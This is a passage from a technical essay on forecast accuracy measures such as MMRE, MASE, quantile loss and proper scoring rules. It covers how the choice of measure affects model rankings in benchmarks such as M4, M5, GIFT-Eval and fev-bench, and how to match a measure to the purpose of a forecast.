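| Weighted MAPE | Σ\|y − ŷ\| / Σy | Median, lower when averaged over short series | As MAR, undefined only if all actual values are zero | Yes, if the mean is stable |
| MASE | MAR / naive MAR on past data | Median | As MAR, undefined only if the past never changes | Yes, but calm series count for more |
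| Standardised accuracy | 1 − MAR / MAR of random guessing | Median | As MAR, undefined only if all actual values are equal | Yes, but depends on the spread of each data set |
| GMRAE | geometric mean of error / benchmark error, both absolute | Between mode and median if log-normal | Breaks down if either error is zero | Yes |
| AvgRelMAE | weighted geometric mean of MAR / benchmark MAR | Median | As MAR, needs a non-zero MAR for both methods | Yes |
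| Mean squared error | mean of (y − ŷ)² | Mean | Defined | No, squares the unit of the data |
| RMSSE | root of squared error / naive squared error on past data | Approximately the mean | Undefined only if the past never changes | Yes |
| RSD | root of Σ((y − ŷ) / x)² / (n − 1) | Mean | Defined if x is above zero | Only if size has the same unit |
| LSD | root of Σ(e + s²/2)² / (n − 1) | Mean if log-normal | Undefined if either is zero | Yes |

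## Whether the choice of measure changes rankings in large comparisons

In theory, different forecasts can score best on two error measures, but the measures can still rank real forecasting methods in the same order. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) is a large empirical study of the measures most common in research and business. It tested whether the ranking of methods changes significantly from one measure to another, and whether forecasts get worse when an analyst fits a model by one measure and judges it by a different one. The study found "only small discrepancies" between measures, especially within the same class (percentage, relative or scaled errors).

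This is the best evidence that the dispute over MMRE matters less in practice than the formulas imply. How widely it applies depends on how the rankings were produced and what kind of data they were based on.

### Average ranks and average errors

Koutsandreas and colleagues focus on average ranks, which are calculated by ranking the methods on each series separately and then averaging the ranks. On a single series, MASE, weighted MAPE and the ratio of a method's MAR to a benchmark's MAR all equal the method's MAR divided by a number that is the same for every method. These three measures therefore have to give identical ranks, so part of the agreement follows from how they are defined.

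When each method makes one forecast per series and the methods are ranked within each series, even MMRE and MAR give the same ranks, because MRE divides every method's error by the same actual value. Averaging these ranks also removes MMRE's bias toward low forecasts. For a log-normal outcome with a median of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.8, a forecast of 527 hours has the lowest expected MMRE, at 58%, compared with 79% for the median. But the median is closer to the outcome than 527 hours is in 63% of cases, so it gets the better average rank.

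Average ranks can therefore be almost the same under every measure while average errors differ widely. A researcher who chooses the model with the lowest MMRE is comparing average errors.

### Fitting by one measure and judging by another

Fildes and Makridakis (1988) argued in *Forecasting and loss functions* that it is impractical to fit a model and judge it by the same criterion, because one forecast serves many purposes. They also saw little evidence that doing so would change how methods compare, whichever measure of performance was used.

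Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, tested this on the 1,001 series of the first Makridakis forecasting competition. Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average of past values in which recent values count most. They used three versions: single smoothing, which has no trend, Holt's method, which adds one, and damped smoothing, in which the trend fades. They fitted each version by five criteria and then scored its forecasts of later values. These are the results for two of the criteria, with the usual least-squares starting values and MAR in thousands:

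| Method | MAPE, fitted by MAPE | MAPE, fitted by squared error | MAR, fitted by MAPE | MAR, fitted by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 16.9% | 17.0% | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Holt | 19.9% | 19.8% | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Damped | 16.8% | 17.0% | 14.9 | 12.2 |

Fitting by MAPE lowered the later MAPE by at most 0.2 percentage points. Across all five criteria and several sets of starting values, the MAPE of single smoothing stayed between 16.7% and 17.1%. Only the MAPE of Holt's method varied widely, from 18.7% to 30.5%, and the large differences came from forecasts more than six periods ahead.

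Single exponential smoothing has one setting, which controls how quickly the forecast follows new data. Changing that setting cannot cut every forecast by a third, whatever criterion is used to fit it. A neural network or a regression with a free intercept can be fitted to make such a cut, so the result for exponential smoothing is weak evidence about them.

The choice of measure also changes the ranking of methods in the table. Holt's method clearly has the highest MAPE, but when it is fitted by squared error, its MAR is about a fifth lower than that of single smoothing. This is probably because MAR is averaged over series of very different size, so it depends mostly on the few largest. Fildes and Makridakis had shown a similar problem with squared errors in the first competition, where methods did well on mean squared error solely because of a small number of the 1,001 series.

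### The M4 competition

The M4 competition scored forecasts of 100,000 series on two measures, symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) and MASE. The organisers divided each entry's sMAPE and MASE by those of a benchmark and averaged the two ratios. Kolassa (2020) objected in an invited commentary, *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*. Each entrant could submit only one number per period, and one number generally cannot minimise both expected errors.

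*A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) lists how much the ten best entries improved on an average of three exponential smoothing methods, measured by sMAPE and by the combined score. The improvement in MASE in the last column is calculated from those two figures and is accurate only to a few tenths of a point.

| Entry, in order of the combined score | Combined score | sMAPE | MASE (approximate) |
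|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smyl | 8.6% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| 2. Montero-Manso and others | 6.7% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 3. Pawlikowski and others | 6.3% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| 4. Jaganathan and Prakash | 6.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 5. Fiorucci and Louzada | 6.1% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 6. Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 7. Shaub | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 8. Legaki and Koutsouri | 4.1% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| 9. Doornik and others | 3.7% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
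| 10. Pedregal and others | 3.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

Smyl ranks first on both sMAPE and MASE. Jaganathan and Prakash rank second on sMAPE but about sixth on MASE, and Doornik's team drops from seventh on sMAPE to last of the ten on MASE. The rank correlation between the sMAPE and MASE columns is about 0.77, where 1 would mean identical orders. Second and sixth place are no more than about one and a half percentage points apart on either measure, so these changes in rank reflect small differences in accuracy.

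Kolassa's objection is correct, but it probably explains only part of this. In the earlier table, the best forecasts under sMAPE and MASE were nearly the same, even for skewed log-normal and gamma outcomes. The two measures differ more in how they weight the series, because MASE gives more weight to series that barely moved in the past.

The leading methods also tended to make the same errors. Agathangelou and colleagues found that the ten methods had nearly identical error curves on the easiest and hardest series of most categories. When methods make the same errors at the same time, changing the measure raises or lowers all their scores together.

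Even this analysis depended on a choice of measure, because Agathangelou and colleagues picked the hardest series by average MRE. They plotted the errors as (y − ŷ)/y and described negative values as underestimates, although the formula is negative when the forecast is too high. On one of the hardest series the scale runs to −53.7, which means a forecast almost 55 times the actual value. Underestimating a positive quantity could not have produced an error that large, so selecting by MRE favours series on which the methods forecast far too much.

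### When measures agree and when they split

Whether the choice of measure changes rankings depends most on the spread of the outcomes. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts of a log-normal outcome with a median of 1,000 hours, for σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.8. All three forecasts are based on perfect knowledge of the distribution.

| Forecast | Hours (σ = 0.1) | MMRE | MAR | Hours (σ = 0.8) | MMRE | MAR |
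|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under MMRE | 990 | 8.0% | 80.4 | 527 | 58% | 922 |
| Median | 1,000 | 8.0% | 80.1 | 1,000 | 79% | 794 |
| Mean | 1,005 | 8.1% | 80.2 | 1,377 | 115% | 856 |

At a σ of 0.1, the three forecasts are within 15 hours of each other, and their scores would be indistinguishable in any realistic study. Any real difference in skill then determines the ranking under every measure. Suppose a model with good information forecasts the mean, while a model with less information makes the forecast that is best under MMRE. If the first model's σ is 0.1, the second can have a lower expected MMRE only if its σ is at most about 1% larger.

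If the first model, which uses more information, has a σ of 0.8, its expected MMRE is 115%. The rival's expected MMRE can never exceed 100%, so MMRE ranks the rival higher however little information it uses.

A large spread does not distort the ranking if the models forecast the same quantity. Suppose two models forecast the median, one with a σ of 0.7 and the other with 0.8. The first, better-informed model has the lower expected MMRE, 66% against 79%, and the lower MAR, 52% of the mean outcome against 58%. MMRE penalizes both in the same way for not forecasting lower. The ranking can be distorted when one model forecasts the mean and another the median, or when only one is tuned to percentage errors.

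Symmetry helps too, because squared and absolute errors then reward the same forecast, but it isn't enough for MMRE, as the die showed.

These conditions partly reconcile the large comparisons with the reversals in software data. In Makridakis and Hibon's study, single smoothing had a MAPE of 8.7% one period ahead and 26.1% eighteen periods ahead. If the errors were log-normal, centred on the median and equally spread in all series, σ would be about 0.11 and 0.32 at these horizons. The average MAPE over all horizons, 17%, would give a σ of about 0.21, at which the best forecast under MMRE is only 4% below the median. The series surely differ, and some must have a much larger spread. But the regression on the Finnish software projects had a σ of 0.79, at which the best forecast under MMRE is 46% below the median. Agreement between measures on business and economic series is therefore weak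 evidence that they would agree on software projects.

### Intermittent sales in the M5 competition

The Walmart sales data in the M5 competition contain many zeros. Absolute errors can favour a forecast of zero on such data, so in theory absolute and squared errors should rank the entries very differently. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, ranked the top 50 entries by several measures and calculated the correlations between the rankings. The official score was the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), with each series weighted by its sales in dollars.

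| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MASE and RMSSE, both without price weights | 0.94 |
| MASE and RMSSE, both with price weights | 0.93 |
| MASE and sMAPE, both without price weights | 0.89 |
| RMSSE without and with price weights | 0.73 |
| sMAPE without price weights and the official score | 0.49 |

Switching from absolute to squared errors hardly affected the teams' ranking, while changing the weights affected it much more. The switch probably had little effect because of which teams were compared. All 50 knew that the official score used squared errors, so they had good reason to forecast the mean, and a team that submitted zeros would not have reached the top 50.

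Another experiment from the same study supports this reading. The researchers multiplied each entry's forecasts by whatever constant gave it the best score. For sMAPE on individual products, the best constant was zero for every entry, which left all entries tied. Yet sMAPE had agreed fairly well with MASE across the whole competition. So even if a measure ranks the submitted entries sensibly, optimising for it can produce useless forecasts.

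sMAPE was also extremely reliable at that level. When the researchers split the series into random halves, the two halves ranked the entries by sMAPE in practically the same order, with a correlation of 1.00 for individual products. For the official score over all levels of aggregation, from single products to total sales, the correlation was only 0.56, and 0.29 among the top five entries. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore warn that correlations between measures mean less when the measures themselves are unstable.

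Changing the test period altered the rankings more than most changes of measure did. For every measure, the correlation between the rankings for the first 14 days of the test period and those for the last 14 was between −0.20 and 0.10. Little of the original order remained, although the two fortnights also differed in how far ahead the entrants had to forecast.

### Benchmarks of pre-trained forecasting models

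Since 2024 the largest comparisons have tested models that developers train in advance on many series and then apply to new ones. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, compared such models with classical methods and neural networks on 97 tasks drawn from 23 datasets. They scored point forecasts by MAPE and whole forecast distributions by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. They divided both scores by those of the seasonal naive method and averaged the ratios arithmetically. They also ranked the models on each task by CRPS and averaged the ranks. Lower is better in every column:

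| Model | MAPE ratio | CRPS ratio | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, a neural network | 0.86 | 0.56 | 5.7 |
| Moirai (large), a pre-trained model | 0.86 | 0.59 | 6.0 |
| AutoARIMA, a classical method | 0.96 | 0.81 | 13.2 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network | 1.12 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.6 |

PatchTST ranks first and Moirai second on all three measures, but the order below them changes a lot with the measure. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has a higher MAPE than the seasonal naive method but a 40% lower CRPS. AutoARIMA has a lower MAPE than the transformer but a clearly higher CRPS. This reversal comes from the datasets with several variables per series, because on single-variable series the transformer also has the lower MAPE.

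The same model ranks best on both MAPE and CRPS in only three of the seven domains. In sales, where skew and zeros are common, the medium-sized Moirai has the lowest MAPE but a worse CRPS than AutoARIMA. One would expect this if Moirai's forecasts were too low, but the published averages cannot confirm that they were. CRPS also depends on how well a model quantifies uncertainty, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to point forecasts.

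Small actual values are another possible cause. On the nature datasets, the classical method AutoTheta had an average MAPE more than five times that of the seasonal naive method, but a CRPS only 3% higher. The problem can be extreme for series with values between −1 and 1, where the divisor may be close to zero or negative. Hewamalage and colleagues report in their 2022 tutorial that they regularly see papers at leading machine-learning venues apply MAPE to such series.

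Scoring by MAPE also lets developers improve their scores without improving their models. Many pre-trained models output a range of quantiles, so a developer can choose which one to submit as the point forecast. For a log-normal outcome with a σ of 0.8, the 21st percentile minimizes the expected MMRE. Submitting it instead of the median would lower the expected MMRE from 79% to 58%, a larger difference than the gap between PatchTST and AutoARIMA.

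In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) avoid percentage errors in their main results. Across 100 tasks, they score point forecasts by MASE and forecast distributions by the scaled quantile loss, which extends MASE to nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. They cite Kolassa's commentary for the view that mixing conflicting measures within one task leaves the task's objective unclear.

They summarise each measure in two ways. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, and it gives the same order as average ranks. The skill score is the average percentage reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive method, calculated with a geometric mean. The table shows eight of the 21 models, with all figures in percent and higher figures better:

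| Model | MASE win rate | MASE skill | Quantile win rate | Quantile skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2 | 35.5 | 91.4 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | 77.0 | 30.0 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1 | 30.2 | 79.6 | 42.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9 | 29.8 | 69.7 | 41.5 |
| CatBoost | 52.4 | 23.7 | 34.4 | 23.0 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 45.7 | 20.5 | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| AutoETS | 33.1 | 2.3 | 33.0 | −26.8 |
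| Seasonal naive | 20.0 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

Ranked by win rate, the first eight of the 21 models are in the same order under MASE and the quantile loss, and the rank correlation across all 21 is about 0.94. The differences are mostly in the middle of the ranking. CatBoost, which builds forecasts from decision trees, is tenth on MASE but fifteenth on the quantile loss, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer moves from thirteenth to ninth. The most likely explanation is that CatBoost is better at making single forecasts than at estimating their uncertainty.

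The averaging rule can affect rankings as much as the error measure. On the quantile loss, AutoETS wins 33% of its comparisons and the seasonal naive method fewer than 20%, but AutoETS ranks lower by skill score because its average error is 27% greater than the naive method's. AutoETS is somewhat better on many tasks and far worse on a few, and the win rate doesn't measure how much worse. Similarly, in GIFT-Eval, the neural network Crossformer came first on 16 of the 97 tasks, more than any other model, but PatchTST had the best overall averages with only ten first places.

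Shchur and colleagues also estimated which differences between models would hold for a different selection of tasks. They drew 1,000 new sets of 100 tasks from the original ones, with replacement. On the quantile loss, Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead of the rest, but neither TiRex nor TimesFM-2.5 clearly beat the other. Those two swap places on MASE depending on whether models are ranked by win rate or skill score. When Shchur and colleagues gave every domain the same total weight, the ranking changed little.

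The close agreement in fev-bench doesn't show that MMRE ranks models validly, because neither of fev-bench's two measures favors low forecasts as MMRE does. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests whether models can take planned interventions into account, also uses the win rate and the skill score. Its baseline is different (the last observed value), but with a geometric mean the choice of baseline doesn't change the models' order unless some ratios are so extreme that the benchmark caps them.

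## Choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the forecast

Every measure compared so far favours some kind of forecast, so the choice depends on the forecast's purpose. Published advice differs mainly in how precisely users must state that purpose.

### Announcing the measure or naming the target

Gneiting gives anyone who requests a forecast two options. They can announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out which number should score best. Alternatively, they can name a target quantity, such as the mean or the 90th percentile, and score the forecasts with a measure that is consistent for it. He writes that it is "not a meaningful endeavor" to ask for "some" forecast and then score it by "some" measure.

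The first option makes a comparison fair but does not make the forecasts useful. If a company announced that it would score forecasts by MMRE, well-informed forecasters would all give low numbers, and the company would have to plan with those numbers. The second option starts from what the company needs, but it requires a consistent measure, and for some quantities none exists. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular way to quantify financial risk that averages the losses in the worst few percent of cases.

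Jørgensen applied the second option to software in 2019, with the rule that the error measure should match the kind of estimate the company requested. If the company wants an estimate that the project is as likely to exceed as not, it should score absolute errors. If it plans to add up the estimates for many tasks, it should ask for means and score the squared error of the total. He concedes that a company may struggle to put its losses into a formula, or may care about several kinds of loss at once. Even then, the rule can prevent an obvious mismatch. It helps less with old records that don't include the kind of estimate requested.

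Foss and colleagues advised researchers to give theoretical reasons for a model and not to rely on one score. Gneiting accepts several measures if all are consistent for the target. For forecasts of the median, a researcher could report MAR together with the average size of the log accuracy ratio. If the two disagree, one model is probably better on large projects and the other on small ones. Adding MMRE would only bias the comparison toward models that forecast low.

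### A project where underestimates cost more

Sometimes the user can say how much money forecast errors would cost. Suppose a company has to reserve developers for the project from the earlier examples, which has a median of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.6. Each reserved hour that the project doesn't need costs €20. Each missing hour costs €60, because the company has to hire contractors at short notice.

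Reserving one more hour costs €20 if the project doesn't need it and saves €60 if it does. The company should therefore keep adding hours until

20 · P(y ≤ ŷ) = 60 · P(y > ŷ)

This happens when the probability that the reserved hours are enough is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. The right forecast is the 75th percentile, which is 1,499 hours here. In general, it is the quantile at level α, where α is the cost of a missing hour divided by the sum of the two costs.

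The matching error measure is the quantile loss:

- α · (y − ŷ) if the forecast is too low
- (1 − α) · (ŷ − y) if the forecast is too high

With an α of 0.75, each missing hour counts 0.75 and each unneeded hour 0.25. The quantile loss times €80 is exactly what the error costs the company, so average quantile loss ranks all models, bad or perfect, in the same order as cost. With an α of 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so MAR suits a company for which a missing hour costs as much as an unneeded one.

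| Hours reserved | Quantity | MMRE | MAR | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 | Mode, best under MMRE | 0.45 | 607 | €34,300 |
| 1,000 | Median | 0.54 | 541 | €25,600 |
| 1,197 | Mean | 0.67 | 565 | €22,600 |
| 1,499 | 75th percentile | 0.93 | 678 | €21,100 |

MMRE ranks the four forecasts in the wrong order, from the most costly to the least. The forecast it ranks first, 698 hours, is the 27th percentile, which would suit a company that loses about 2.6 times as much on an unneeded hour as on a missing one. MAR also ranks the cheapest forecast last.

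The company needs only a rough estimate of its costs. If it wrongly believed that a missing hour cost only twice as much as an unneeded one, it would reserve 1,295 hours and pay about 3% more than necessary. How the cost grows with the number of missing hours can matter more. If a long overrun also triggers a contractual penalty, the cost is no longer proportional to the missing hours, and the company should score past forecasts by the money they would have cost.

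### Asking decision-makers about their losses

Many users can't give a price per unit of error. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, proposes asking users questions to determine their losses. His main application is estimates, such as county populations, for areas of very different sizes.

An impartial decision-maker looks at pairs of an actual value and an error, and rates each pair from 0% (completely unacceptable) to 100% (completely accurate). The analyst subtracts each rating from 100 to get a loss, and then fits the formula

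loss = |y − ŷ|^p · y^q

by a regression on logarithms. Coleman wants q to be negative, so that an error of 500 people matters less in a city than in a village. He also wants p + q to be positive, so that an error of 2% matters more in the city. The relative error has a p of 1 and a q of −1, which add up to zero, so MMRE treats 2% of a village and 2% of a city as equally serious.

His example compares three sets of estimates for six areas with actual values from 100 to 100,000. It uses p = 2 and q = −1, which he takes from the Webster–Sainte-Laguë method of allocating parliamentary seats rather than from anyone's answers.

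| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the largest area | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Error in the four middle areas | 2% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Error in the smallest area | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| MMRE | 2.00% | 2.50% | 1.97% |
| Average loss | 11.1 | 2.9 | 18.2 |

MMRE and Coleman's loss rank the scenarios in opposite orders. Scenario 2 halves the error in five areas but has the worst MMRE, because the estimate for an area of 100 is off by 10. Most users would probably prefer the ranking from Coleman's loss. But the total absolute errors are 3,322, 1,670 and 4,124, so MAR gives that ranking too. The example is therefore stronger evidence against MMRE than for an elaborate replacement.

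Coleman reports no trial of the questionnaire with a real decision-maker. His formula also assumes that errors of the same size are equally bad in both directions, so the company with the €20 and €60 hours couldn't use it. He doesn't discuss the formula's bias towards low forecasts. Gneiting's rule about weights implies that multiplying the squared error by 1/y makes the harmonic mean the best forecast. For the project with a median of 1,000 hours, the harmonic mean is 835 hours, 30% below the mean. The bias is negligible for population estimates that are within a few percent of the truth, but it would matter for software.

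Coleman warns that forecasters could choose p and q to make their own work look good, so he wants only disinterested parties to use the method.

### Forecasts that must add up

Retailers forecast the sales of each product in each store and the totals for regions and product groups. They usually require the detailed forecasts to add up to the totals. The 2022 commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* points out that this requirement conflicts with most error measures.

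Its example has two products, and demand for each follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a mean of 2 units. The table shows the best forecast for each product, the sum of those two forecasts, and the best forecast for combined demand.

| Measure | Each product | Sum of the two | Total, if independent | Total, if correlation is 0.78 | Total, if correlation is −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
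| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAR | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| MMRE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

If the two products sell independently, the forecast of total sales that scores best under MMRE is almost twice the sum of the best-scoring product forecasts. Total sales vary less relative to their mean than each product's sales do, because high sales of one product partly offset low sales of the other, and MMRE's bias shrinks as relative variation falls. A retailer that used MMRE at every level would therefore reward product forecasts that don't add up to the total forecast it rewards.

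MAR, MASE and weighted MAPE all favour the median, so they cause the same conflict on a smaller scale. Only squared error and its close relatives avoid it in general, because they favour the mean, and means always add up. The commentary calls it "inherently nonsensical" to use MAPE to judge forecasts that must add up. It accepts absolute errors if the distributions are symmetric, but daily sales of one product in one store rarely have a symmetric distribution.

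Some forecasts don't have to add up. A store that wants to run out of stock on only one day in twenty needs the 95th percentile of its daily demand. The 95th percentile for a warehouse that serves many stores is almost always smaller than the sum of the stores' figures, since the stores seldom all have a busy day at once. Forcing these forecasts to add up would leave the warehouse with stock it doesn't need.

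### Why naming the mean may not settle the ranking

Suppose the user has decided on the mean. Squared error is consistent for it, but so is a whole family of measures known as Bregman functions. Each comes from a convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards:

S(ŷ, y) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ) · (y − ŷ)

If the true mean is μ, the expected score of a forecast ŷ exceeds that of μ by φ(μ) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)(μ − ŷ). This is the height of the curve φ at μ above its tangent at ŷ. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the mean is always a best forecast. Under mild conditions, no measure outside the family is consistent for the mean.

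Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Choosing φ(t) = −ln t gives a measure that econometricians call QLIKE:

QLIKE = y/ŷ − ln(y/ŷ) − 1

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of actual value to forecast, so it has no unit and treats a 20% error the same on projects of any size. These properties made MMRE popular, but unlike MMRE, QLIKE is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean. Like MMRE, it is asymmetric, with a score of 0.31 for a forecast of half the actual value and 0.19 for a forecast of double. A measure can therefore treat high and low errors unequally without favouring biased forecasts, and when the target is the mean of a skewed quantity, it must treat relative errors somewhat unequally.

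Two measures from this family can disagree about imperfect models. For example, a data set might contain equal numbers of small projects, with a mean of 100 hours, and large ones, with a mean of 1,000. Model A forecasts 100 hours for small projects and 1,300 for large ones, while model B forecasts 200 and 1,000. Each model misses the mean for one kind of project.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
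|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess in squared error | 45,000 | 5,000 | B |
| Average excess in QLIKE | 0.016 | 0.097 | A |

One model might overestimate large projects by 300 hours, or 30% of their actual effort, while another overestimates small projects by 100 hours, or 100%. Knowing that the user wants a forecast of mean effort isn't enough to decide which error is worse.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out when such disagreements cannot occur. All Bregman measures give the same ranking, on average over unlimited data, if the models meet three conditions:

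- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Both models have the correct form for the information they use.
- Neither has any error in its estimated parameters.

Under these conditions, the better-informed forecaster states the true mean given everything that either forecaster knows, so no consistent measure can rank the other first on average. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the measure.

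In practice, at least one of these conditions nearly always fails. Patton simulated 10,000 values of a series that behaves much like US inflation. One forecast repeated the latest value, which is slightly wrong for this series but requires no estimation. The other used the correct formula with coefficients estimated from the previous 100 values. Squared error ranked the simple forecast first, but Bregman measures with φ(t) = |t|^k ranked the estimated model first once k was above about 3.5.

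He found a similar reversal in real forecasts of US inflation over 136 quarters. Professional forecasters were slightly better than a survey of consumers on squared error, but the consumers were better when k was above 3.5. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that it affected these surveys. In one comparison between two individual professionals, the ranking was the same on every measure he tried.

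Patton concludes that only Gneiting's first option is enough. Whoever requests a forecast should announce one measure that is consistent for the quantity they want. Forecasters can then fit their imperfect models to the errors that matter most, although with little data a different fitting method may work better. Patton considers it risky to average the results of several measures, because the average can hide a real advantage on the measure the user cares about.

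Recent work in other fields has reached the same conclusion. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance premiums, selects a single Bregman measure because one of two comparable pricing rules is unlikely to win on all of them. It discusses a subfamily of these measures whose rankings stay the same when the insurer converts its figures into another currency. This is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't decide between squared error and QLIKE, which both meet it. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example with shares of three categories, in which two consistent measures rank two forecasts differently.

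### Murphy diagrams

What can a user do who knows the target but not the exact measure? Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show how to check all the consistent measures at once. They prove that every Bregman measure is a weighted mixture of very simple scores, one for each threshold θ:

S_θ(ŷ, y) = |y − θ| if θ lies between ŷ and y, and 0 otherwise

Each simple score corresponds to a decision. Ehm and colleagues give the example of an investor who can pay θ for an unknown return y. Similarly, a company can build a software system for y hours of work or buy a finished one for the equivalent of θ hours. It buys if the forecast is above θ. If the forecast and the actual effort y are on the same side of θ, the company decides correctly and loses nothing. Otherwise it loses the difference between y and θ.

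A Murphy diagram plots the average of this score against θ, with one curve for each model. It is named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in the 1970s. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model is at least as good under every measure that is consistent for the mean. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the measure. With real data, the analyst has to check only a limited number of thresholds, because the difference between two models can change direction only at certain points.

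The curves for the two models above differ in two places. At thresholds between 100 and 200 hours, model B sometimes makes the company buy a small system that it could have built more cheaply. At thresholds between 1,000 and 1,300, model A does the same with large systems. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while QLIKE weights them by 1/θ², so a threshold of 150 counts about 54 times as much as one of 1,100. The diagram doesn't show which weighting is right, but it does show that model B is the better choice for a company that only buys large systems.

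Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for the two inflation surveys, using 129 quarters. The curves cross, with the professionals better at low thresholds and the consumers better at high ones. Ehm and colleagues suggest that the consumers came closer to the high inflation rates before 1992. However, the 95% confidence band for the difference includes zero at every threshold. The result was clearer for forecasts of the probability of a US recession, where the professionals beat a statistical model at all thresholds over 186 quarters.

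Clear wins may be uncommon, however. In an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 events, only three of the 45 pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other throughout. With so few events, chance alone will make many curves cross.

Ehm and colleagues call Patton's advice "a very valid point", especially if forecasters are paid by their score. But they list situations in which nobody can single out one measure. A national weather service has countless users with different costs, a firm may keep its costs secret, and a researcher who develops a general method has no particular user in mind. Most comparisons of software effort models resemble the last case. Murphy diagrams suit these situations, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) also recommends them because testing every Bregman measure directly would be much harder.

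### Scoring whole distributions

A forecaster can also give the whole probability distribution instead of a single number. The company with unequal costs can then use the 75th percentile, and a budget planner can use the mean of the same forecast.

Such forecasts need a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the distribution they really believe in. It is strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score. Two common rules, written so that lower is better, are

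logarithmic score = −ln f(y)

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here f is the forecast density, and F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most z. 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which GIFT-Eval uses, adds up the squared differences between F(z) and 1{y ≤ z} over all thresholds z.

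Both rules remove the problem at the centre of the dispute over MMRE, because a forecaster no longer has to guess which quantity the user has in mind. They also detect errors that point forecasts conceal. Suppose three forecasters all state a log-normal distribution with the correct median of 1,000 hours, but only one states the correct σ of 0.6. These are their expected scores:

| Stated σ | MAR of the median | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
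|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (too confident) | 541 | 8.62 | 425 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 541 | 7.82 | 393 |
| 1.2 (too cautious) | 541 | 8.13 | 485 |

MAR can't separate the three forecasts, while the two proper rules, the logarithmic score and CRPS, both rank the correct one first. The logarithmic score penalizes the confident forecaster more than the cautious one, for treating outcomes that occur quite often as nearly impossible, whereas CRPS penalizes the cautious forecaster more, for giving too much probability to efforts of many thousands of hours.

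The choice of proper rule therefore still matters, for the same reason as before. Patton proves that all proper rules rank forecasts the same way under his three conditions, but may rank them differently otherwise. He simulated returns like those of US shares, in which large losses are more common than large gains. A normal distribution fitted to the last 100 days' returns scored better than the empirical distribution of those returns on a version of CRPS that weighted gains and losses equally. The empirical distribution scored better when the weights emphasised losses.

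Bolin and Wallin studied two properties that can guide the choice, sensitivity to scale and sensitivity to outliers. King (2023) summarises their results in *Choosing the right forecast*. CRPS has the unit of the data, so cases with large uncertainty dominate its average, much as large projects dominate MAR. The logarithmic score avoids this problem but is often more sensitive to outliers. If the forecast is a normal distribution, the logarithmic score's penalty grows with the square of the distance between outcome and forecast, while CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that solves the scale problem and a modified version that solves the outlier problem, and they conjecture that there may be no rule that solves both.

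Forecasts that must add up to a total remain difficult even when they are stated as distributions. The distribution of the total depends on how the parts vary together, so the forecaster has to state a joint distribution for all the parts. According to the commentary on hierarchical forecasts, scoring rules for joint distributions are still "in [their] infancy".

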